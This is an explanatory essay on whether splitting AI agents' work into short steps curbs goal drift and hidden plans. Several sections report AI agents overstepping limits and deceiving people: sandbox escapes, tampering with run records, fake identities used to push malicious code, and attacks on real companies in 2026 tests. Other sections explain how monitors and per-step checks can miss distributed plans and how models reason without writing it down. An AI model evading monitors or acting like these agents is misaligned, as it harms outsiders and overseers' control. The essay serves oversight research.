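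Redwood Research suggests limiting the spread of an aim by using separate memory stores, deleting memory regularly, and running some copies of the model without long-term memory. One of those copies could monitor the others. A bad aim that existed only in the notes would not affect it, but it might miss bad actions because it lacked the background to understand them, and it would cost more to run. Developers could also ask the model to look for signs of trouble in its memory. A model influenced by a note might not report it, so developers could also count how often later calls refer to each entry. Redwood Research thinks that several of these measures could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance if developers carry them out well.

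Automatic defences against outsiders have protected some models better than others. One defence that Pulipaka and colleagues tried cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories in the chat setting to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence brought it back up to 64.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same defence kept the rate at zero against both the original and the adapted attack.

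At 250 words a minute, a person would take four minutes to read a 1,000-word note, so reading one for each of 10,000 claims would take about 670 hours. Passing less free text would reduce that time. An insurer could let the weather call return only "storm confirmed" or "not confirmed", and keep longer notes for the few claims that need them.

Limits like these work against the purpose of the notes. Anthropic points out that a context reset works only if the handoff contains enough for the next agent to continue. A simple claim might need only three fields, but a difficult bug could need pages of failed attempts. Clearing the notes also leaves other kinds of state in place, such as a flaw an agent has put in the code or a false entry it has made in a customer's file.

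A developer who keeps stored state readable, short and easy to delete has more control over it than over anything in the model's weights. The argument that memory restores the long horizon is strongest when a business splits the work but lets agents write anything to a shared store.

### Memory that people can't read

These remedies mostly depend on memory being text. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, warned that this may change. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-profits, and examined memory design as one of five sources of information for overseeing AI systems. In Taylor's summary, today's systems store memories in text, but future ones might use vector memory or keep updating their weights between sessions.

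A vector memory is a list of numbers that a model can use directly but a person can't read as text. Many products already use vectors to search for relevant memories, but the memories themselves are still text. If they were stored only as vectors, a reviewer could delete a memory but couldn't read it to decide whether it should be deleted. The AISI researchers recommend that developers keep memory in text where possible, and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

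According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on features that may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in a December 2026 follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. That finding concerns monitoring in general, not memory in particular, but commercial pressure could make memory harder to monitor too. Redwood Research suspects that developers who insist on readable memory may fall behind competitors who don't.

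Updating the weights during use would do more damage to the case for splitting, because the weights could then carry a record of earlier calls as well as an aim. Redwood Research describes a lab that trains its model every few days on recent conversations, code and events so that the model can recall them without having them in its context. A fresh call without notes or logs could then start with information about what earlier calls had done. That record would remain in the weights even if the business using the model split its work into very short steps and deleted every file.

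Some kinds of continued training would carry over much less information. If training reinforces the answers that people rate highly, the raters decide what gets through, and it would be hard for a model to pass on a specific message. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe changing weights after deployment as a subject of research, whereas memory features are already widely used. If labs do adopt the practice, they could still return to an earlier version of the weights, but they would first have to work out when the problem began, and they would lose everything useful the model had learned since that version.

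## Whether splitting the work reduces goal drift

Clearing the context can interrupt a hidden plan, but it also removes the customer's request, the spending limit and the developer's other initial instructions, unless the harness puts them back. Splitting could therefore make scheming harder and goal drift worse, so the two need separate evidence. Drift is much easier to study, because researchers can choose the goal and measure how far an agent departs from it.

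### The first measurements

Arike and colleagues had agents manage a portfolio at a fictional firm, in a simulated stock market where each time step was one trading quarter. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks furthered this goal, and the rest furthered the competing goal of profit.

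The researchers tried two ways to make the agent drift from its goal. In the first, the agent received news of competitors' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once it began to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal. In the second, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, then notice when the fund had reached a set size and switch back.

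The main score compares the test with an undisturbed run:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, undisturbed − the same share in the test

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2. Drift in the other direction counts as zero. A second score measures inaction, based on the stocks the agent kept but should have sold after switching back.

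The four models date from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profit, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's one and only goal, and that it should ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the drift. Switching back to an earlier goal was harder, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. In 240 runs, its drift score for active investment decisions never rose above zero, though in the hardest runs it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

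A long context evidently doesn't have to cause drift. Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by first replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case. They then restored the normal messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. Agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that this explains drift better than distance from the original instruction does.

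The paper calls the evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also a little odd, because an agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having taken up any other goal.

If this is right, short steps protect an agent from goal drift only when the agent can't see what it did before. Pausing for approval doesn't hide that history from the agent.

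### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to maximise profit for 30 quarters while messages pressed them to care about the environment. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

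The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the first 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, and gave its full history to a newer model for the next ten. The standard versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. When the history included a 32-quarter phase of pursuing the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

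The system prompt contained the exact correct goal throughout, so restating the goal doesn't reliably prevent drift when an agent can also see 30 quarters of a weaker model ignoring it. The same problem appeared in another experiment without a weaker model. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

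This matters for businesses that give simple steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the harness passes the full transcript, the expensive model may pick up the cheap one's drift, and testing the expensive model alone would not reveal this. Passing only the goal and the current state of the job should help. The experiments didn't test that arrangement, though it would be the most informative comparison for judging task splitting.

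In the 32-quarter test, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Starting a new agent without the transcript would not remove those stocks, and the agent might reasonably assume that the client wanted them.

Inherited drift was milder in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where agents sorted a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio. The agents were told to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first, so a low drift score here measures obedience and is not clearly a good result.

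### Rules that disappear from summaries

To avoid passing on the whole history, a harness usually passes on a summary, which may leave out the instructions along with the old behaviour. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this makes an agent break a rule. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then worked through a long series of harmless tasks until the harness compacted the history. Finally, a user asked it to do what the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent had broken the rule, for instance by looking at the address on the email.

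Across seven models and nine rules, the results were:

| What the agent had in its context | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at all | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, plus the rule word for word | 0% |

The violations came almost entirely from summaries that left the rule out. In the 90 trials where a separate model judged that the summary had kept the rule, agents never broke it. They broke it in 38% of the 315 trials where the rule was missing. These figures include trials in which an attacker had planted text to get the rule removed.

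The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. With summaries written by GLM-5.1, violation rates stayed between 7% and 13% whichever of three models acted on them. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ranged from 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1 had looked immune when it summarised its own work, but it broke the rule 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summary. A business may therefore gain little from picking a reliable model to take the actions if that model works from a less reliable model's summaries.

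Shorter and more frequent summaries increased violations. Cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, and four rounds of compaction raised it from 0% to 78%.

Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for actions like leaking secrets, which models often refuse even without a rule against them. That reluctance comes from training and is stored in the weights, which compaction doesn't change. The argument that a disposition survives any division of the work therefore applies to good dispositions too. But an insurer can't expect a lab to have trained the model to follow that insurer's AUD 250 approval limit.

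Chen measured adherence directly, though to a rule rather than to an overall goal. The agents no longer had the rule, whereas "drift" suggests that they gradually lost interest in it. The summaries were deliberately short and every test ended with a request for the forbidden action, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real work. The finding that restoring the rule eliminates the violations is more likely to hold there. Restoring it took about 47 tokens, and agents with the restored rule still completed 99% of similar but permitted requests.

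Keeping the rule in the system prompt also worked, because many harnesses leave the system prompt unchanged when they compact the rest of the context. The rules at risk are those that arrive later, in a user's message, a memory entry or a document. In a business, these could easily include most of the rules specific to the job.

### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handoff between agents can mention a rule without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who notices that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but still sends the document.

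They ran 1,296 episodes in which a reviewing agent had correctly identified such an obstacle, and varied how the information reached the agent that would act. When the harness passed on the description of the obstacle directly, as structured data, it stayed intact every time and no agent took a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve later weakened the description in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% of the agents receiving them took the forbidden action. Several rounds of compression weakened it in 97.2% of cases but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9%.

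Those rates depend heavily on the experiment's design. Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff that were likely to cause trouble, and they set up the acting agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. The results show what a bad handoff can do, but they don't measure how common bad handoffs are.

Their repair experiments are more useful to a developer. With damaged handoffs, agents took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding a description of the missing approval reduced this only to 73.4%, but labelling the handoff with an explicit instruction to stop reduced it to zero. The agent handling the next step apparently needs to be told what the rule requires of it, which a description of the problem may not convey. For example, an agent handling a food-spoilage claim may need to be told "Do not pay until the customer has proved the power cut"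 rather than "Proof of the power cut is outstanding."

Repeated summarising also loses what agents have learned for themselves. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from keeping its full history.

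When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. Some of the loss came from shortening the record to 300 characters, but most came from basing each note on the previous one. In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer consult the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, with notes no longer than before. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list helped little.

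Liu measured what the agents knew, rather than whether they kept to a goal. The agents also had to work out the goal of each game themselves. A goal already put into words should be easier to pass on, since software can copy it without understanding it.

### Whether fresh contexts help

One reason to clear an agent's context is that agents perform much worse as it fills up. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents the same 15 kinds of office task with varying amounts of material to read. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material, but only 34% with 128,000. Agents forgot earlier instructions, stopped exploring too soon and got details wrong. Managing the context, for example by removing old tool results, could raise success rates substantially. The score measured only whether the agent finished the task, so it doesn't separate forgotten instructions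 from other kinds of failure.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures in more than 3,100 agent runs by cause. As tasks required more steps, planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, became the dominant causes. Splitting the work could reduce forgetting if each step receives the constraints that apply to it, but whoever divides up the work still has to plan it.

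Some long runs fail for reasons that a fresh context might not fix. *The Horizon Gap* describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. In some runs, every model got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison of two ways to use an agent skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. Normally an agent loads the instructions into its own context and follows them. In the other method, a subagent gets the package, does the work in a fresh context and returns only the result.

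Every model did at least as well in the shared context as in the fresh ones when the skill packages were written by people in the usual way. The researchers then used AI to write new packages that stated what each subagent needed to receive and return. With these packages, the subagents did better, especially when the model was small, and their performance held up better as the researchers added irrelevant tools to the main context.

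A fresh context helped when the step had a clear contract, but otherwise it could leave the subagent without something it needed. The test favoured the new packages because the AI wrote them from successful attempts at the same tasks. It also measured only task accuracy, and a subagent can fulfil its contract even when the main agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, came closer to separating the effect of splitting from the effect of checking. Their harness divides an everyday request, such as revising a slide deck, into as many as six subtasks. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the detailed history. The harness keeps the original request throughout, and at the end a verifier compares the result with it and can send the work for repair. The researchers ran 104 tasks with splitting and verification each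 switched on or off:

| | No final check | Final check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.771 | 0.804 |
| Split into subtasks | 0.804 | 0.821 |

Splitting alone and checking alone each gained about 3.3 points out of 100, but splitting added about ten minutes to the average task, while checking added only two. Adding splitting to checking gained only 1.7 more points, which could easily be chance with 104 tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two partly fix the same failures.

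They built the harness partly to prevent goal drift, but they didn't measure drift. A model marked the finished work against a list of criteria, only some of which concerned following instructions, so an agent could lose marks for a factual error even if it had stayed faithful to the request. All four versions also used the same memory management system, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an agent kept its whole history.

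So the evidence that fresh contexts help is about task completion, and the studies that measured adherence didn't compare split work with unsplit work. Completion and adherence probably overlap somewhat, since an agent that forgets a requirement will often fail the task. But an agent could also finish a task by ignoring a requirement, as Chen's agents did when they sent the email.

### Erratic failures and consistent ones

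In the stock-trading studies, drift meant moving towards a particular rival goal. An agent on a long job might instead become erratic and serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and separated the consistent part of the error from the random part:

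error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct payout on a claim is AUD 200. An agent that always pays 230 has a bias of 30 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that pays 170 half the time and 230 the other half is right on average, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 900, but only the first looks like it is pursuing its own goal.

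Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions and coding. In both, failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

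This is encouraging for task splitting, because repetition can reduce random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. MAKER's voting on the Hanoi puzzle relies on the same effect. Hägele and colleagues also note that variance tends to build up over a long run unless something corrects it, and a check between steps could do that. Repeating a step is less practical once the agent has taken an action such as sending an email or paying a claim.

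Hägele and colleagues caution that their main tasks had clear right answers, and they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, they would expect consistent errors to dominate as models improved. They also had no good way to measure bias on open-ended questions.

There is a further problem with using this result to dismiss hidden goals. Suppose a model pursues a wrong goal from start to finish in a fraction p of its runs, and behaves perfectly in the rest. Scoring a bad run as 1 and a good run as 0 gives

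bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error-incoherence = 1 − p

If a model settles on a bad goal in 1% of runs and sticks to it, its incoherence is 99%, even though each bad run is perfectly consistent. The measure compares runs with each other, so it can't distinguish this model from one that is erratic within a run. Models do sometimes stick to one goal this way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, a model whose goal was changed halfway through a run almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely.

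### When splitting reduces drift and when it adds to it

Splitting the work should reduce goal drift when software copies the original goal and its limits into every step and leaves out the transcript of earlier behaviour. Chen's results support copying the goal and limits, and the inherited-drift experiments show why the transcript should be left out. Each step still needs facts about the job so far, which the harness can pass as specific fields or draw from the full record.

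A check also helps more if the checker has the original request. A checker that compares the work only with the latest summary will approve work that faithfully follows a distorted instruction. Shen and colleagues add that drift builds up from actions that each seem plausible, and that a check on the finished work may catch it only after the agent has done a lot of work. Shorter steps would let the checker compare the work with the original goal earlier.

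Splitting is likely to increase drift when each step works from a summary of the previous summary. Suppose a job takes 60 actions and a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each summary. With steps of 20 actions, there are two handoffs, and the rule reaches the last step about 90% of the time. With steps of three actions, there are 19 handoffs, and the rule reaches the last step only about 38% of the time. If software copies the rule into each step instead, the number of handoffs doesn't affect whether it survives.

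Exact copying also creates a problem, because goals sometimes change for good reasons. A customer may withdraw a claim, or a manager may raise the spending limit halfway through a job. If the harness keeps restoring the old instruction, the agent will keep following it, so somebody needs a way to replace the original. Chen found that a forged operator update got agents to break a restored rule 17% of the time. Warning them that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%. Chen proposes sending genuine changes through a separate channel, outside the text that the model reads.

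## Whether a check on one step can reveal a plan spread over many

A checker who has the original request can catch an agent that has drifted, because the work will differ from what the customer asked for. A model with a hidden aim is harder to catch, since its work might match the request at every step.

### What ordinary checks test

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes three things that effective monitoring could detect: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy. Most business checks concern mistakes, and the human reviewers Pan and colleagues describe were there mainly to verify outputs.

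For the AUD 250 food claim, a reviewer can confirm that the storm happened, that the policy covers spoiled food and that the payout is within the limit. All of this can be true whatever led the agent to approve the claim. Suppose the agent also recommends the same firm for every fridge repair. If the firm is competent, each recommendation is reasonable, and a person reviewing one claim can't see the preference because it shows up only in the totals across claims.

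Some automatic checks look for unauthorised actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, which checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files at once, before it runs. The software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have missed the action in 11% of cases. If its misses were independent, a check that catches 89% of destructive actions would almost certainly stop a plan that needed several of them. It would do little about the fridge repairer, because recommending a firm is not a destructive action.

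AI developers and researchers do most of the monitoring for unsanctioned strategies. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to watch other models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. An insurer is unlikely to build such a system itself. How well a monitor would detect a long plan depends partly on how much of the job it receives at once.

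### How the chances of detection add up

The case for short, checked steps relies on repetition, because a plan that needs many bad steps gives the checks many chances to catch it. If a check notices each harmful step with probability d, independently of the others, then for a plan with n harmful steps

P(the whole plan escapes notice) = (1 − d)^n

With a 10% chance of noticing each of 20 harmful steps, the plan escapes about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20). The result depends heavily on the 10%:

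| Chance of noticing each harmful step | Plan with 1 harmful step escapes | Plan with 20 harmful steps escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If each step of a plan looks harmless on its own, a check on one step has almost no chance of revealing the plan, and 20 such checks are little better than one. If a single step is enough to do the harm, there is only one chance to catch it, however many other steps the job contains.

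Repeated checks also catch fewer plans when they all miss the same things, as they usually will if a business applies the same check to every step. Suppose the check catches 20% of harmful steps in half of all plans and none in the other half, because those plans exploit something it doesn't test. It still catches 10% of harmful steps on average, but about 51% of 20-step plans escape, compared with 12% if every step in every plan had a 10% chance of being caught.

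Checks may also catch a plan too late. If each step has a 10% chance of being caught, a plan has a 59% chance of getting through its first five steps undetected. If the fifth step is a payment, the money will probably be gone before anyone notices.

It therefore makes sense to put the strongest checks on the steps that people can't undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A business with a similar mix could have a person examine all the irreversible ones. This would still miss some harmful steps, since a flaw in code is easy to reverse until somebody exploits it, and a reviewer would have no particular reason to examine it.

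### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so its records show how long people keep up step-by-step checks. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also become more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

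Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent work. This seems fair, although some people may just have been changing a default they disliked. Watching could even be better for catching a plan spread over many steps, because someone who follows a whole run might see how the actions fit together.

The reasons people give for interrupting Claude are less encouraging, because suspicion about what it was trying to achieve isn't among the common ones Anthropic lists. The most common reason is to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next part themselves or had changed their requirements. People were supervising the quality and speed of the work, as one would expect from customers with no reason to suspect anything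 else.

Dropping the approval prompts may lose less protection than it seems. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But Willison thinks fatigue is a real problem and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make agents safe.

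People also check less of the work on complex jobs. Among tasks that customers ran through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Customers might also review the finished work later, which Anthropic can't observe. Even so, people seem to examine the smallest share of steps in the jobs that have the most room for a plan.

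Claude's questions make up for some of this. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the model is unsure what the user wants, but a model with a hidden aim might know exactly what the user wants and would have little reason to ask when it mattered.

### Splitting can narrow the overseer's view

Anthropic can follow whole workflows in Claude Code because it runs the product. For agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public interface into sessions. It therefore had to analyse 998,481 tool calls one at a time, and can't reconstruct how the actions combine into longer sequences.

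Splitting can make this problem worse. The final request of one long run usually contains much of the job's history, so a monitor that reads it can follow what happened. With a split workflow like Nemo's, the model provider would receive a storm lookup in one request and a payout calculation in another, with no reliable sign that they belong to the same claim. Hiding the rest of the claim from each call also hides it from anyone who monitors the calls separately. If the insurer divides the steps among models from different companies, no provider receives all the pieces.

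The insurer can connect the calls more easily, since its harness records which ones belong to which claim. But insurers mostly check whether claims are right, while model providers have the most experience looking for misaligned behaviour. So the insurer may have the full record, while the model provider has the monitoring that could help interpret it.

Linking the requests would help the provider monitor them, but it would also reveal much more about its customers' businesses. Anthropic wants the industry to develop ways to link requests while preserving privacy.

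### Reasoning that models don't write down

A monitor can look for a plan inside a single step by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only actions and final outputs works far worse than monitoring this reasoning. In one test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), GPT-6 Astra monitored for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of cases when it saw only the actions and 99% when it could also read the reasoning.

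Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if a model needs to write down its thinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a test of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models solved problems that take about six minutes at most.

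The separate estimate for Astra covers more than maths, but it is rougher. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks used, so the tests were too easy to show the limit of its ability. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They estimated that the tasks Astra can do half the time without written reasoning are between eight minutes and an hour long, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might pass some of the hypothetical tasks, and would have said only that the figure was probably above eight minutes. This is a good objection, so the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

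Astra's ability is also uneven. For an 80% success rate, the estimate falls to about a minute and a half, and Astra did badly without written reasoning on some number puzzles that take people less than a minute. A model that can solve a hard maths problem without written reasoning may be unable to plan a theft that way. But Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, before Astra, the length of task models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. The researchers who made the Astra estimate had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this length could pass seven minutes by 2028.

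OpenAI expects monitoring of written reasoning to get harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. According to OpenAI, Astra already has more of this control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

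### Whether short steps leave less to read

A model that looks up one storm may need only a few lines of reasoning, or none. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference paper from OpenAI's study, reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. AISI found similar evidence when its researchers asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In a short step, a model would have to keep it up over far less text. MAKER's 750-token limit would have left a monitor with very little to read per call.

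So short steps may well make each step harder to monitor. This is an inference from separate findings, because none of these studies compared a whole job with the same job cut into steps. The models in AISI's test were also explicitly told to omit something, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it in ordinary use.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, 20 short steps could contain about as much reasoning in total as one long run, and if so, a monitor that reads all of it together loses little. Second, a fresh context removes any thinking the model didn't write down. If a model works out a plan in one call without recording it, the next call has to work it out again or find it in a note, a file or an earlier output. Splitting could therefore leave less to read inside each step but force more of a plan into the text that passes between steps, where a monitor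 can inspect it.

AISI also tested a monitor that could read only a model's actions. In simulations, models tried to escape a sandbox without setting off an alarm. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

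That last result is encouraging about elaborate plans, but complex actions aren't the same as long sequences of actions, and models often suspect they are being tested. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. That description fits a scheme that needs careful coordination across many steps better than one that needs a single plausible action.

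### Reviewing the whole job

When each step looks harmless on its own, a reviewer can also judge the steps together. An insurer's harness can label every call with its claim number, save its inputs and outputs, and give a reviewer the linked record together with the finished file. The agents don't have to receive any of this, so the weather call can still get only a date and a location while the reviewer sees all six calls. Sandoval and Rushing (2025) found that a checker of divided work needs to see the surrounding task as well as the piece being checked.

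Linking helps partly because weak signs of trouble add up. Suppose a small oddity, such as an unexplained extra lookup, appears in 5% of an honest model's steps and 20% of the steps of a model with a hidden aim, independently from step to step. In a 60-step job, the honest model will produce three oddities on average and the other model twelve. A checker who raises an alarm at every odd step will flag 95% of honest jobs at least once, and people will soon learn to ignore the alarms. A checker who can count oddities across the job might raise an alarm only at eight or more, which would catch about 93% of the bad jobs and wrongly flag about 1% of the honest ones.

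The same reasoning applies across jobs. The fridge recommendations look normal even in the complete record of one claim, so somebody has to compare many claims to find the favoured firm. Ordinary fraud can also show up as a pattern across claims, and an insurer that already compares claims to catch fraudulent customers could check its agents' decisions the same way at little extra cost.

A linked record also lets people work out afterwards what went wrong. In their May 2026 report on oversight, Taylor and colleagues treat investigating incidents as a separate task, alongside testing models before release and monitoring them in use. The record is reliable only if the agent can't change it, which is a reason to use an append-only log. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their own run records, although their reasoning remained transparent when they did so, and METR found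 no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

Reviewing the whole job has drawbacks that a quick check of each step avoids. Somebody has to read a much longer record or pay for a model to read it. A review at the end also comes after the emails and payments have gone out, so irreversible steps still need their own checks beforehand, made with access to the record so far. The review can also miss a flaw in finished work that looks right, such as a program that passes all its tests, if a single call introduced the flaw and nothing else in the job looks odd.

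## What the 2026 incidents show about how much time an agent needs to do harm

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or companies during security tests. The tests were versions of "capture the flag", an exercise in which an agent has to break into a computer system and bring back a piece of secret data as proof. All three published enough detail to show roughly how long the agents took and what they did in that time.

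### Fake identities and a careful reviewer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

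Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent made up several people online and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

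AISI dates all of this activity to 25–28 July, so no agent can have kept it up for more than about four days. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. By then, cautious people outside AISI had stopped the worst attempts. One was the maintainer. Another, a member of the public, suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the attempt only narrowly failed.

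Some state also carried over between runs, although nobody had planned for it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and material it had set up. Later agents found and used these. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what the agents had left there.

### Long searches and quick attacks

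*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents involving seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | How it went wrong | What it did to outsiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated the real internet as a simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | The session timed out |
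| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
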